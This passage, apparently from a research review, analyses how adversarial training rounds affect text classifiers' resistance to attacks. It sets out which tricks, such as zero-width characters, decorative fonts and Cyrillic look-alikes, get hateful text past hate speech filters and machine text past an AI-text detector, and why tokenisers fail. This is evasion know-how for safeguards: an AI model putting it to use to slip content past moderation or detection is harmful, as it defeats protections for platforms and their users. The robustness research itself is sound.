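A score of 49.35 corresponds to a recall of 0.4935 / 0.5065, or 97.4%. A score of 33.3 is two thirds of the maximum, but it corresponds to a recall of only 50%.

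An independent figure supports the conversion. M2's score on unaltered text converts to a recall of 91.5%, close to the 91% that Vidgen and colleagues report for it on the hateful sentences. For M4 the two figures are 97.4% and 95%, a small difference that could come from a different training run. The converted scores give the following recall, in per cent.

| Alteration | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | All rounds |
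|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 91.5 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 97.8 |
| Words run together | 58.8 | 92.3 | 95.0 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| Look-alike keyboard characters | 51.2 | 90.9 | 90.7 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| Words split apart | 51.0 | 89.4 | 78.9 | 89.4 | 86.9 |
| Typing errors | 48.1 | 79.1 | 74.9 | 86.9 | 84.8 |
| Look-alike Unicode characters | 29.2 | 64.9 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 66.8 |
| Inserted punctuation | 15.2 | 54.0 | 48.2 | 43.0 | 22.1 |
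| Decorative fonts | 19.6 | 37.1 | 48.5 | 37.8 | 28.1 |
| Inserted spaces | 12.6 | 18.7 | 42.1 | 18.2 | 17.6 |
| Zero-width characters | 0.0 | 27.0 | 43.9 | 9.1 | 0.6 |

Bitton and colleagues write that zero-width characters reduce a model's accuracy on HateCheck to less than 15%. That figure matches the average of the five macro F1 scores, which is about 12 on a scale that ends at 50. The scores average about 16% when converted to recall, so the claim is roughly right, but recall ranges from 0% to 44%.

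The alterations now fall into two groups. Hiding zero-width characters in a hateful sentence gets it past M4 more than nine times out of ten, and decorative fonts, extra spaces and punctuation also get most sentences through. Typing errors, split words and keyboard look-alikes get only about one in ten through. On this evidence, syntactic attacks vary in how hard they are to stop, and calling the whole class unsolved is too pessimistic for some of them.

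More rounds of retraining do not reliably help with the worst group of attacks. M3 catches 44% of the sentences with zero-width characters, M4 catches 9%, and the model trained on every round catches 0.6% (15 of 2,563). The same decline appears with fonts and spaces. A model that cannot interpret a text must still return a label, and its choice of label may be mostly due to chance in training. If so, M3's 44% is not evidence that it can interpret these sentences.

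### The false alarms that HateCheck cannot reveal

The two tests give different results for look-alike keyboard characters. On HateCheck, recall rises from 51% for M1 to 91% for M4, which suggests the rounds helped. On the pooled test set, M1 and M4 have the same score.

The likely reason is that the pooled set contains harmless texts and this version of HateCheck does not, so a model that flagged every sentence would get a perfect score on HateCheck. If 54% of the pooled set is hateful, as in the dataset as a whole, and M4 catches 70% of the hateful entries after the alteration, then a macro F1 of 52.4 implies that it wrongly flags about 64% of the harmless ones. If it catches 90%, it must wrongly flag about 77%. In round 4, M4 wrongly flagged 23.7% of the harmless entries, even though annotators had written those to fool it.

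M4 is unlikely to miss most of the hateful entries in the pooled set, although a model that did so and raised few false alarms could get the same score. M4 catches 91% of the hateful sentences in HateCheck, though its recall must be somewhat lower on the pooled set because the entries there are often subtler. It has probably learned to treat symbols in place of letters as a sign of hate, whoever writes them. It could well have learned this from its training data, where such spellings were on the list of hateful tricks but not on the list of harmless ones.

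On a real platform, this failure would remove friendly messages that use "@" for "a", rather than let hate through. Bitton and colleagues do not report precision or recall for the pooled set, so the calculation cannot go further.

With zero-width characters, the error runs the other way, at least at first. M1 flags none of the altered HateCheck sentences. If it also labelled everything harmless on the pooled set, its macro F1 there would be about 32, and it was in fact 35. (Its accuracy would have been about 46, which is another sign that these scores are macro F1.)

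### How severe were the alterations?

One objection is that the experiment altered far more of each text than an ordinary user would, since someone who wants to hide an insult from a filter needs to alter only the insult. Bitton and colleagues drew new settings at random for every text. Judging by the settings' names, the program altered 30% to 100% of the words and 10% to 40% of the characters in those words, wherever an alteration allowed such a choice. The midpoints are 65% and 25%, so a 20-word post would have about 13 altered words.

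Bitton and colleagues also did not ask people whether they could still read the altered texts, and a text that nobody can read no longer insults anyone. In their example, inserted punctuation turns "This is augmented text" into "Th.i.s ,isa.ug;m!en't?ed,te!x.t", which a patient reader can decipher, though a whole paragraph of it would be tiring. Some of the altered texts in the test may have been harder to read, and a low score on those would be weak evidence against the classifier.

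The objection is strong for punctuation, spaces and typing errors, but very weak for zero-width characters, which readers can't see however many there are. Text written entirely in decorative fonts also remains mostly legible. Zero-width characters and decorative fonts are two of the alterations that make M4 miss most hateful sentences, so the most damaging results do not depend on unreadable text.

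HateCheck offers some evidence about lighter alterations, because part of its "unaltered" text already contains them. Röttger and colleagues deliberately misspelled 760 of the 2,563 hateful sentences in five ways: swapped letters, missing letters, missing spaces between words, spaces inside a word ("k i l l") and digits for letters ("sh1t"). M4's recall of 97.4% means it missed about 66 sentences. Even if all of these were misspelled, it caught at least 694 of the 760, or 91%. With the slightly lower recall that Vidgen and colleagues report, the minimum would be about 83%. In the original study, Google's Perspective caught about 76% of the same misspelled sentences.

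So M4 can handle one altered word in a short sentence whose other words are intact, but it fails when a program puts spaces throughout the text. It's unclear how much the rounds contributed to its success on single altered words, because M1's score on the 760 sentences is unknown, the annotators had practised several of these misspellings, and a model can often classify a hateful sentence correctly from its other words.

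In other respects, the attacks in the experiment may have been too weak. Apart from 98 texts that security specialists altered by hand, the alterations were random. The program did not search for the words that most influenced the classifier or retry failed attempts, and a human attacker can do both. Using a single random draw also adds some noise to the scores. With 4,120 texts, sampling error alone is about 1.5 points in either direction, so differences of one or two points between M2, M3 and M4 are not meaningful. The drop of 20 to 34 points under eight of the nine alterations is far larger than that margin.

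### Ordinary spelling mistakes

If heavy alteration were the whole explanation, the rounds might still help with everyday misspellings. The stress test on which Nie and colleagues found almost no change, from 86.2% to 86.3%, tests this, because its alterations are very light. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) built it from the MNLI development data in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. A program alters only one word, picked at random from the second sentence of a pair, for instance by swapping two neighbouring letters.

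Even before RoBERTa was trained on any adversarial examples, one misspelled word lowered its accuracy by only four to five points, from 90.6% on the unaltered pairs. Some of the older models that Naik and colleagues tested lost much more, and one of them dropped from 74.2% to 51.1%. After three rounds, RoBERTa scored 91.0% on the unaltered pairs, and the misspelled word still lowered its accuracy by four to five points. On the half of the test with unfamiliar kinds of text, the loss was 4.0 points before the rounds and 3.9 after them.

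The rounds of retraining could have recovered only a few points here, and an improvement of a point or two might have been too small to notice. But they recovered practically none. This agrees with the result of Bitton and colleagues, although the task here was different and the alteration was not extreme.

Facebook AI included a similar check in Dynaboard, the scoring system for Dynabench. A program alters the test texts, and the robustness score is the percentage of the model's predictions that stay the same. The alterations are mainly typing errors, including keyboard slips, misspellings and changes to punctuation or capitals. The announcement gives the example "baaaad restuarant", which is still negative despite the misspellings. Facebook AI reported the following scores for hate speech in 2021.

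| Model | Predictions unchanged (%) |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 81.94 |
| ALBERT | 79.98 |
| RoBERTa | 79.09 |
| T5 | 78.52 |
| BERT | 77.35 |
| FastText (an older, simpler method) | 71.12 |
| Same label for every text | 100.00 |

All of these models except the last were trained on data from all four hate speech rounds. Typing errors still changed the label that RoBERTa, the model the annotators had been attacking, gave to one text in five. With two labels, each change either introduces an error or corrects one, so RoBERTa's accuracy may have fallen by as much as 21 points or by much less. In Bitton and colleagues' experiment, simulated typing errors lowered the macro F1 of the model trained on all rounds by 18 points, which is compatible with this.

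As the last row of the table shows, a program that ignores the text and always gives the same answer gets a perfect robustness score, so the score is meaningful only alongside a measure of accuracy. Facebook AI gave no score for a model from before the rounds, so Dynaboard can show that a weakness remained after four rounds, but not whether the rounds reduced it. Dynaboard's default ranking gave robustness only an eighth of the total weight, the same as each of speed, memory use and fairness, while performance received half.

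### A test from 2026

These experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used the networks of that time. RoBERTa is still used for classification, however, and a recent experiment on another task found a similar contrast between a text's content and how its characters are encoded. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, attacked a RoBERTa classifier that labels English texts as written by a person or by a machine. An attack succeeded when the classifier labeled a machine-written text as human-written.

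The language model Mistral-7B-Instruct first rewrote machine-written texts three times over, with instructions to make them sound more human, and only 5% of the rewritten texts got past the classifier. Simplifying the sentences with another model got 6% past it, and translating the texts into French, then German, then back into English got 2% past it.

The next attack kept the wording but replaced some letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin "a".

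| Share of characters exchanged | Average number of exchanges per text | Texts that got past the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 13% |
| 10% | 30 | 32% |
| 15% | 45 | 40% |
| 20% | 60 | 41% |
| 30% | 89 | 41% |

A reader would see no difference at any of these rates. Even at the lowest rate, changing about 15 letters in a text worked more than twice as often as three complete rewrites. The results are also relevant to the complaint that Bitton and colleagues altered too much, because most of the effect had appeared by the time one letter in ten had changed.

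The comparison overstates the classifier's resistance to rewriting. At its normal setting, the classifier also labelled 76.3% of human-written academic abstracts as machine-written. A classifier this biased towards the machine label will keep applying it after a paraphrase, whether or not it has recognised anything in the text. Creanga and Dinu conclude that it responds largely to the variety of vocabulary, which the rewriting increased. They tested one classifier, in English only, and nobody had retrained it on rounds of human attacks, so their result cannot show what such rounds achieve. It does show that, in 2026, a classifier of this type could withstand thorough rewording and still fail on a text that would look unchanged to a reader.

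## Why do the rounds not teach a model to ignore altered characters?

Four explanations are plausible. The tokeniser may break altered words into pieces that mean little to the network. There may be far more possible alterations than annotators can write examples for. Annotators may seldom write altered text, or checkers may reject it. Contrast sets may train a model to react to small edits that it should ignore. The evidence for the tokeniser's role is strong, at least for two kinds of alteration. The other explanations rest partly or entirely on conjecture, and the one about contrast sets is the weakest.

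### How one character breaks up a word

Suppose a tokeniser's vocabulary contains the word "excellent", the fragments "ex", "cell" and "ent", and every individual character. The tokeniser reads from left to right and always takes the longest piece that matches.

| Text | Pieces | Number of pieces |
|---|---|---|
| excellent | excellent | 1 |
| ex cellent | ex, cell, ent | 3 |
| exce.llent | ex, c, e, ., l, l, ent | 7 |

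BERT's tokeniser splits words in roughly this way. RoBERTa's uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from the smallest units and joins neighbours that often occurred together in a large body of text. An inserted character has a similar effect, because it separates letters that the tokeniser would otherwise join.

While learning from general text, the network learns a list of numbers for each piece, which it uses as a starting point for working out what the piece means in a sentence. The list for "excellent" reflects thousands of sentences in which people praised something. The lists for fragments of the word are less useful to a classifier, because "cell" may point towards prisons or biology and a lone "l" carries almost no useful information. Later layers of the network could in principle put the word back together, but only if training has taught them how.

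In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) attacked RoBERTa with ten kinds of alteration on three tasks: NLI, detecting toxic comments, and labelling each word's part of speech. Inserted symbols and look-alike characters did the most damage. Eger and Benz attribute this partly to the tokeniser, which splits text at characters outside its vocabulary and so produces more pieces. RoBERTa can represent any character as a sequence of bytes, but a sequence that was very rare in its training data is little more useful than an unknown character. In a long text, the extra pieces can push the ending past RoBERTa's maximum length, so the model never receives it. This truncation should hardly affect short sentences like those in HateCheck.

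Merged words did less harm, which Eger and Benz also attribute to the tokeniser. Byte-pair encoding can often recover the two words in "soupwas" because their letters are still next to each other.

They did not test this explanation separately. They found that, across all the alterations, RoBERTa's losses rose roughly in line with the number of characters changed, so some attacks may look worse than others mainly because they change more of the text.

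### Five models with the same training data

The NLI results of Bitton and colleagues are a better test of the tokeniser's role, although they did not present them as one. They tested five models trained on the same data: SNLI, MNLI, FEVER (a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia) and all three rounds of *Adversarial NLI*. The table gives each model's accuracy, in per cent, on the 1,000 test examples from round 1, where guessing would score about 33.

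| Alteration | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | T5 | BERT | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1 | 65.0 | 58.9 | 53.8 | 63.0 |
| Zero-width characters | 35.5 | 36.2 | 34.3 | 53.8 | 31.9 |
| Decorative fonts | 40.0 | 39.1 | 50.1 | 36.4 | 62.3 |
| Look-alike Unicode characters | 44.3 | 44.9 | 42.1 | 38.2 | 53.4 |
| Inserted punctuation | 32.4 | 34.6 | 32.7 | 32.6 | 34.4 |
| Inserted spaces | 36.4 | 33.2 | 38.5 | 40.2 | 33.6 |
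| Look-alike keyboard characters | 45.3 | 44.7 | 44.2 | 39.6 | 44.0 |
| Typing errors | 46.7 | 48.1 | 44.2 | 42.9 | 45.0 |
| Words split apart | 45.5 | 46.6 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 44.3 |
| Words run together | 60.1 | 59.9 | 57.2 | 48.0 | 58.3 |

Zero-width characters reduce RoBERTa's score almost to the level of guessing but do not lower BERT's. Decorative fonts reduce BERT's score almost to the level of guessing and lower ALBERT's by less than a point, yet ALBERT fails completely on zero-width characters. So neither BERT nor ALBERT is more robust overall. Size cannot explain the pattern either, because ALBERT is by far the smallest of the five models, with 17 million parameters compared with RoBERTa's 125 million. The differences also cannot come from the rounds, because all five models had the same adversarial examples.

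With zero-width characters added, BERT's accuracy on the tests from rounds 2 and 3 is again exactly what it was on unaltered text, 44.8% and 44.0%. A network that had learned to tolerate invisible characters would still classify a few of the 3,200 texts in the three tests differently. The simplest explanation is that the characters never reach the network.

The documentation of BERT's tokeniser supports this. According to Apache OpenNLP's *Class BertTokenizer*, which describes a version modelled on the original, the tokeniser first removes control characters, turns every kind of white space into single spaces and separates each punctuation mark from the surrounding text. The source code of a widely used library, shown in docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.22.2*, contains the same cleaning step. Zero-width characters are formally "format" characters, a category related to control characters but separate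 from them, so these descriptions alone do not quite settle whether the tokeniser deletes them, but BERT's unchanged scores make it very likely.

The decorative bold or Gothic "H" that people paste into posts is a separate character from the ordinary "H", with its own code. Unicode classes such variants as "compatibility" equivalents of the ordinary letters, and software can convert them to those letters with a standard procedure called NFKC or the related NFKD. A weaker procedure, NFD, only separates accented letters into a letter and an accent. The version of BERT's tokeniser that ignores capitals applies NFD and then deletes the accents. An example in Hugging Face's *Normalizers* turns "Héllo Wörld" into "hello world" this way. These steps would leave a Gothic "H" unchanged, which fits BERT's failure on decorative fonts.

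ALBERT and T5 use another tokeniser, SentencePiece. Its documentation, in Debian's *normalization.md*, lists several conversion rules built on NFKC. This probably explains why ALBERT can read the fonts, and why it does better than the others on look-alike Unicode characters, some of which are also compatibility variants. (The Cyrillic "а" is not one. Unicode treats it as a separate letter from the Latin "a", so NFKC leaves it alone.)

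T5's loss of nearly nine points with the fonts is harder to explain. Some decorative styles add a separate mark to each ordinary letter to strike it through, and NFKC keeps those marks. The gap may arise because ALBERT's tokeniser strips them and T5's does not, but this is a guess.

A cleaning rule can also make the problem worse. If a tokeniser replaces a zero-width character with an ordinary space, it splits the word just as a space typed by the attacker would. The scores of ALBERT and T5 are consistent with this, since both models do about as badly with zero-width characters as with inserted spaces, or slightly worse.

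For zero-width characters and fonts, the comparison comes close to proving that the tokeniser determines whether a model withstands the alteration. It also gives a rough idea of how much the rounds contributed. None of the tokenisers repairs inserted punctuation, and all five models score within two points of guessing on it. The tokenisers don't repair typing errors either, and these lower the models' scores by between 11 and 18 points. Wherever an alteration barely affected a model, something that happens before the text reaches the network can explain why.

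The comparison does not explain why training failed to make up for a poor tokeniser. RoBERTa receives strange pieces, but a network can learn to interpret them from enough examples.

### Too many variants to practise

A ten-letter word has nine gaps between its letters. An attacker can leave each gap empty or put an invisible character in it, which gives 2⁹ − 1 = 511 altered versions of the word. With three different invisible characters to choose from, each gap has four possibilities, and the number of altered versions rises to 4⁹ − 1 = 262,143. A post of 20 five-letter words has 80 such gaps, so even one kind of invisible character allows 2⁸⁰ − 1 altered versions, or about a million billion billion.

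Vidgen and colleagues collected 41,255 entries in four rounds. If every entry had shown a different variant of a ten-letter word, using only one type of invisible character, the whole dataset would have covered about 80 words. Repeating the round 2 data a hundredfold for M3 gave its misspellings more weight but added no new ones.

The arithmetic is certain, but it does not explain much by itself. The number of possible hateful sentences is also astronomical, and the rounds do help with those. A model that can generalise does not need to see every case. The argument also depends on the premise that the network generalises well from one sentence to another but poorly from one altered spelling to another.

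RoBERTa's pretraining text contained words like "threat" and "council" in many contexts, so a few thousand hate speech examples may be enough to change how the model uses them. That text probably contained very few words with invisible characters inside. Eger and Benz similarly suggest that their alterations may be rare in large collections such as Wikipedia. If so, the rounds would have to teach the model to recognise altered words, which is a much bigger task than adjusting how it classifies familiar ones.

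How much the network would have to learn also depends on the tokeniser, because an invisible character changes how the text on either side of it is split. The network could perhaps learn one simple rule to ignore the character itself, but learning to rejoin the pieces takes far more examples. A network that has learned to join "exc" and "ellent" has not learned to join "excel" and "lent", which are themselves words or parts of other words.

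The NLI scores are compatible with this account. RoBERTa scores 46.7% on text with typing errors, which are common in ordinary online text, and 35.5% on text with zero-width characters. However, typing errors may also break up fewer words, which could explain the gap too. A proper test would keep the number of training examples fixed and vary how many different alterations they contain. Neither Vidgen and colleagues nor Bitton and colleagues ran such a test, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

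### What annotators write and what checkers reject

The hate speech rounds included misspellings. Of the ten hateful entries on the round 2 list of tricks, three involved misspellings, six involved phrasing (such as rhetorical questions or a neutral opening followed by an attack), and one was a statement with no trick.

Vidgen and colleagues do not say how many misspelled entries they collected. Half of the 9,996 entries in round 2 were original texts. If half of those were hateful and annotators used the ten tricks equally often, about 750 contained a deliberate misspelling.

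The examples on the list are also narrow. The look-alike characters all disguise slurs, and the spaces between letters disguise slurs or the names of groups. A model can handle such cases by memorising a few dozen disguised words, without learning anything about altered text in general. Decorative fonts and zero-width characters do not appear on the list. Annotators typing into a web form were unlikely to think of them, since ordinary keyboards have no key for either.

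Checkers may have removed some altered text. They could flag an entry as unrealistic, and an expert reviewed original entries with at least two objections and edited entries with one. After round 2, Vidgen and colleagues emphasized realism more in their guidelines, because some annotators had written unnatural texts to fit the tricks. This could have discouraged heavy distortion. But disguised slurs are realistic on social media, and in rounds 3 and 4 annotators took inspiration from real hateful content, which probably contains many such slurs. Without a count of misspellings in each round, we cannot tell which influence was stronger. Rejection cannot explain a lack of zero-width characters, because checkers would not notice them.

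Dinan and colleagues gave workers a more open task, suggesting a topic such as Gouda cheese or bowling only half the time. They hand-labelled the messages for profanity, other offensive words, negation, figurative language, world knowledge and sarcasm, but not for misspelling, so there is no direct count of misspelled messages.

Two figures suggest that disguised spelling was rare. Human labellers found profanity in none of the 100 adversarial messages from round 1, but in 13 of the 100 standard ones. They would probably have recognised a swear word with a digit in it, though an automatic word list would miss it. The adversarial messages also averaged 5.2 characters per token in round 1 and 4.9 in rounds 2 and 3, close to the 5.2 of the standard messages. If workers had often put spaces between letters, the adversarial averages should have been much lower.

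In the 20-round NLI experiment, the payment scheme may have discouraged altered text. Wallace and colleagues paid a bonus for each sentence that fooled the model and passed the label check. Checkers could mark a sentence as "bad", for example if it was very ungrammatical or clearly spam, and the team removed any sentence that more than one checker marked. A writer who scattered full stops through a sentence therefore risked losing the bonus. Writers did produce longer sentences, averaging 12.1 words with an updated model and 10.1 without a model. Payment, instructions and checkers also limit human-written examples, although Wallace and colleagues describe such examples as "only limited by human creativity".

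People given a different task from the annotators wrote different kinds of attacks. Bitton and colleagues asked security specialists to attack hate speech classifiers, at first using tricks they had seen online. Many of their attacks resembled the automatic alterations, including inserted punctuation, decorative fonts and look-alike characters. The specialists also stretched words, censored letters and replaced words with emojis. This is not a controlled comparison, because the specialists differed from the annotators in profession as well as instructions, and in the second half of the session they could read the code of the defence they were attacking. It does show that people readily write character-level attacks when their experience and task encourage it.

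The documents show that instructions and checks steered annotators mostly towards meaning, but it is an inference that this caused the failure on altered text. It can hardly be the whole cause, because M3 gained so little from the misspellings on the list.

### Small edits that matter and small edits that do not

The contrast sets of Vidgen and colleagues, which include about 15,000 edited texts, encourage the model to treat small differences as important. Defending against a character-level attack requires ignoring small differences, because the label should stay the same after the edit.

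In a restaurant review, changing one letter of "I will now come back" gives "I will not come back", which reverses the verdict. Changing one character of the new sentence gives "I will n0t come back", which means the same thing. A model therefore cannot handle both edits correctly by ignoring all small differences or by reacting to all of them. Dinan and colleagues similarly explain that methods for attacking image classifiers transfer poorly to language because a small change to a sentence can greatly change its meaning.

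A model can learn both to ignore altered characters and to notice small edits that change the meaning. People do both, and so would a model that reliably recognised the words. The two skills would conflict only if contrast sets taught the model to react to any small difference, whether or not it changes the meaning, and none of these studies tested whether they do.

The pairs could also teach the model to treat odd spelling as a sign of hate. Suppose an annotator writes a hateful sentence with spaces between the letters of a group's name, then makes it harmless by replacing the name with "the local council". The odd spelling disappears together with the hate, so the model could learn to associate the two. This would fit the false alarms that M4 apparently raises on look-alike keyboard characters. How often annotators wrote such pairs is unknown, but researchers could count them in the dataset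 that Vidgen and colleagues released.

The existing scores offer little evidence that contrast sets made things worse. M2 had no contrast sets in its training data and M3 did, yet their average scores on altered text are almost the same. Practice with misspellings might have hidden some harm from the contrast sets in M3. Vidgen and colleagues suggested that future work train models on only the original entries, and testing those models on altered text would separate the two effects.

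A stronger objection is that Nie and colleagues used no contrast sets in their NLI rounds, yet models trained on their data still drop to chance accuracy when a program inserts punctuation. Contrast sets may add to the problem in hate speech detection, but they cannot be its main cause.

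## Do the rounds protect against word substitution and rephrased sentences?

Retraining helps against semantic attacks, and cleaning up the text may help against character-level ones, but neither clearly protects against word substitution or grammatical rephrasing. Both attacks use ordinary words in ordinary characters, so there is nothing for a normaliser to restore, and any protection has to come from training. In the one study that measured it, two rounds of human attacks gave an NLI classifier no visible protection against word substitution, though the sample was small and a few printed examples suggest some protection. Nearly all the evidence on rephrasing comes from classifiers that never went through rounds. Training them on machine-made paraphrases partly protected them.

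### Word substitution after two rounds

TextFooler is a popular program for word substitution. Jin and colleagues introduced it in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) as a "black-box" attack, which needs only the classifier's output. As Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), it finds the words that most affect that output and replaces them with synonyms, one after another, until the label changes. In the review "The soup was excellent and we will come back", it would probably replace "excellent" first.

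*Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) compared this attack with human ones. The researchers fine-tuned one BERT-Large classifier on SNLI and MNLI, a second on those plus the human attacks from round 1 of *Adversarial NLI*, and a third on all of that plus the attacks from round 2. The table shows the percentage of attacks each classifier got wrong. Guessing among the three labels would get about 67% wrong.

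| Attack | No rounds | Round 1 | Rounds 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human attacks, round 1 | 78 | 56 | 47 |
| Human attacks, round 2 | 73 | 67 | 58 |
| Human attacks, round 3 | 71 | 71 | 62 |
| TextFooler versions of round 1 attacks | 96 | 98 | 94 |

The rounds made human attacks less successful, including those of round 3, which none of the classifiers had trained on. TextFooler's success hardly moved.

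The last row is based on very few examples. Sinha and colleagues rated 100 TextFooler examples by hand and counted only the 51 that still had a correct label. The three classifiers got about 49, 50 and 48 of these wrong. If TextFooler's success rate had fallen as much as that of the human attacks, the last figure would have been about 30, so the rounds clearly did not help that much. But with so few examples, a drop of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed.

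TextFooler's task was also easier because it altered human attacks rather than ordinary sentences, and BERT-Large got 78% of such attacks wrong even before any program altered them. The last column is therefore more informative than the first. After two rounds, the classifier got 47% of the human attacks wrong and 94% of the versions with substituted words, which suggests that the substitutions cancelled any improvement from the rounds.

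The 51 valid examples may not be typical either. In one discarded example, TextFooler changed a film's "director" to its "headmaster" and misspelled his name, so the passage no longer entailed the sentence. In one valid example, "Sir John Peebles started out as a teacher" became "Monsieur John Peebles commenced out as a teacher". The passage doesn't mention his early career, so it still neither entailed nor contradicted the sentence, but all three classifiers labelled the sentence as entailed. A clumsy synonym can easily break an entailment but seldom changes the correct label when the passage leaves the matter open, so the valid examples probably include too many of these open cases. A classifier that tends to answer "entails" will do badly on them.

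Other attack programs have the same problem with labels. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, cite a check of several methods for altering text. Many of the altered texts no longer fit their original label, or human raters disagreed about them.

A few examples in the study suggest that the rounds sometimes help. Six are NLI examples altered by BERT-Attack, another substitution program, which uses BERT to propose the replacement words. Four of the six kept their label. The classifier trained without the rounds got none of these four right, the one trained on round 1 got two, and the one trained on both rounds got all four. The study also shows eleven hate speech entries altered by TextFooler, nine of them with a correct label. A classifier trained on round 1 of the hate speech data got four of the nine right, and one also trained on round 2 got all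 nine.

These examples are too few to give a rate, and the later classifiers had probably trained on the unaltered originals. Still, they are a reason not to assume that the TextFooler result for NLI also holds for hate speech. When a program swaps one word in a hateful sentence, the other words often still show that it is hateful, but in NLI a single word can decide whether a passage entails a sentence.

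### Training on substituted words

Training on TextFooler's examples, which would be much easier to produce, might help a classifier withstand human attacks even if training on human attacks does not prepare it for TextFooler. To test this, Sinha and colleagues added machine-made examples to the training of the classifier that had been through round 1. The table shows the classifier's accuracy, in per cent, on the human attacks of each round. The last two rows are for their own programs, which imitate human attackers.

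| Examples added | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| TextFooler | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Direct imitation | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| Imitation with controlled exploration | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

TextFooler's examples removed nearly all the benefit of round 1, since BERT-Large had scored 21% on this test before training on any human attacks. On the other two tests, accuracy stayed below the 33% expected from guessing.

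This verdict on word substitution as training material may be too harsh, because something else seems to have gone wrong. The same classifier fell from 82% to 13% on SNLI and from 77% to 7% on MNLI, which contain no attacks. Random errors in the labels would only pull accuracy towards 33%, so scores this far below that mean the classifier has learned something systematically wrong.

One possible cause is that TextFooler's label errors are unbalanced, because so many of them are pairs still labeled "entails" after the word changes broke the entailment. Another is a mistake in how the software coded the three labels, which could also explain why TextFooler's success rates were so far above the 67% expected from guessing. Both explanations are conjectures, but the drop from 44.1% to 24.1% should not be used to measure how synonyms affect a classifier.

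On the hate speech task, training on substituted words caused no such collapse and did little harm, but it brought no benefit against later attacks. Sinha and colleagues trained on rounds 1 and 2 and measured AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1. With TextFooler examples added, AUC went from 0.76 to 0.78 on round 2, from 0.78 to 0.77 on round 3 and from 0.77 to 0.76 on round 4. The changes on rounds 3 and 4 are about as large as the standard error over three training runs. Sinha and colleagues attribute the small gain on round 2 to its contrast sets, which are built from similarly small edits.

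### Programs that imitate human attackers

Sinha and colleagues argue that substitution programs fail because people attack differently, making larger changes to a text and learning from each other's successes. The two programs Sinha and colleagues built therefore learn from human-written examples. Both use T5, a language model that turns one text into another and is about as good at these tasks as BERT-Large. Any gain should then come from the examples, not from a stronger model.

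The simpler program is direct imitation (DI). During training, T5 receives a passage and a label and learns to reproduce the sentence the human attacker wrote. T5 then writes up to 100 new sentences for each training example. For hate speech, which has no separate passage, T5 receives the first half of the text and writes the rest.

DI often writes sentences that do not fit the intended label. To address this, imitation with controlled exploration (ICE) adds a small classifier that uses T5's internal activations to estimate the label of the unfinished sentence at each step. ICE then adjusts T5 slightly to make the intended label more likely before T5 adds the next piece of text. In practice, ICE mostly recombines phrases from earlier attacks. For example, it combined a sentence about the growing population of Nassau County with one about the Crystal Mountain Resort to produce "Crystal Mountain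 population increased from 2010 to 2016."

ICE raised accuracy on round 2 from 32.5% to 43.4%, and DI raised it on round 3 from 29.4% to 40.2%. The study's abstract reports only the better of the two programs for each round. As a control, Sinha and colleagues had the programs imitate ordinary examples from SNLI and MNLI. DI then did not improve accuracy on any round, while ICE gained one point on round 2 and four on round 3 but lost ten on round 1. Most of the benefit therefore came from the human attacks rather than from having more text.

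The imitations did about as well as another round of human writing. When the classifier trained on the 45,460 human examples from round 2 instead of the imitations, it reached 41.6% on the round 2 test and 38.4% on round 3. When it trained on human examples from both rounds, adding ICE's imitations of them raised its round 3 accuracy from 38.4% to 42.8%.

DI's success is surprising because only 39% of its rated examples had a correct label, compared with 78% for ICE and 51% for TextFooler. The number of wrong labels alone therefore cannot explain why TextFooler's examples were harmful and DI's useful, although the kind of error might. A high success rate did not make examples useful either, since TextFooler had the highest. After two rounds, the classifier also misclassified 79% of DI's valid examples and 88% of ICE's. It evidently had trouble with new variations on round 1 attacks whether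 or not they relied on synonyms, which makes TextFooler's 94% look less exceptional.

The gains are limited, since accuracy of 43% is only ten points above guessing. ICE also lowered accuracy on SNLI from 82% to 75% and on MNLI from 77% to 66%. DI needed roughly a thousand human examples for a clear gain on later rounds, and 100 brought none. For hate speech, both programs helped on round 2, where DI raised AUC from 0.76 to 0.84. On rounds 3 and 4, DI did not help, and ICE added 0.02 on each, about the size of the standard error.

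Nobody attacked the improved classifiers either, and new attackers might quickly find other weaknesses. Sinha and colleagues warn that imitation could lower performance on attacks produced in a different way, such as TextFooler's, but they did not report whether imitation protects against TextFooler.

### Rephrased sentences

Testing a classifier on grammatical rephrasing requires many sentences with a new structure and the old meaning. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) built a program that rephrases a sentence to fit a requested structure. They started with more than 50 million pairs of English sentences. One sentence in each pair came from a collection of English–Czech translations, and the other was a machine translation of the Czech version back into English. The two usually mean the same but often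 differ in structure.

A parser, a program that analyses grammar, then represented the structure of every sentence as a tree. The paraphrase network learned to produce the second sentence of each pair from the first sentence and the second sentence's tree. After training, a user can give the network any sentence with a different tree. Because a full tree is tedious to specify, the user gives only its top two levels, called a template, and another network fills in the rest. The template for "She drove home" is just a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase.

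In one example, the program turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". A film review classifier labelled the original correctly but got the paraphrase wrong, though nearly all the words were the same.

Iyyer and colleagues used ten templates to paraphrase each test sentence. They counted a sentence as broken if the classifier had labelled the original correctly but got at least one paraphrase wrong. This happened to 41.8% of the film review sentences and 33.8% of the examples in SICK, an entailment dataset of short, simple sentences. The true failure rates are lower because some paraphrases didn't keep the original meaning. When people labelled a sample of the successful attacks, they agreed with the original label in about 77% of cases on both tasks.

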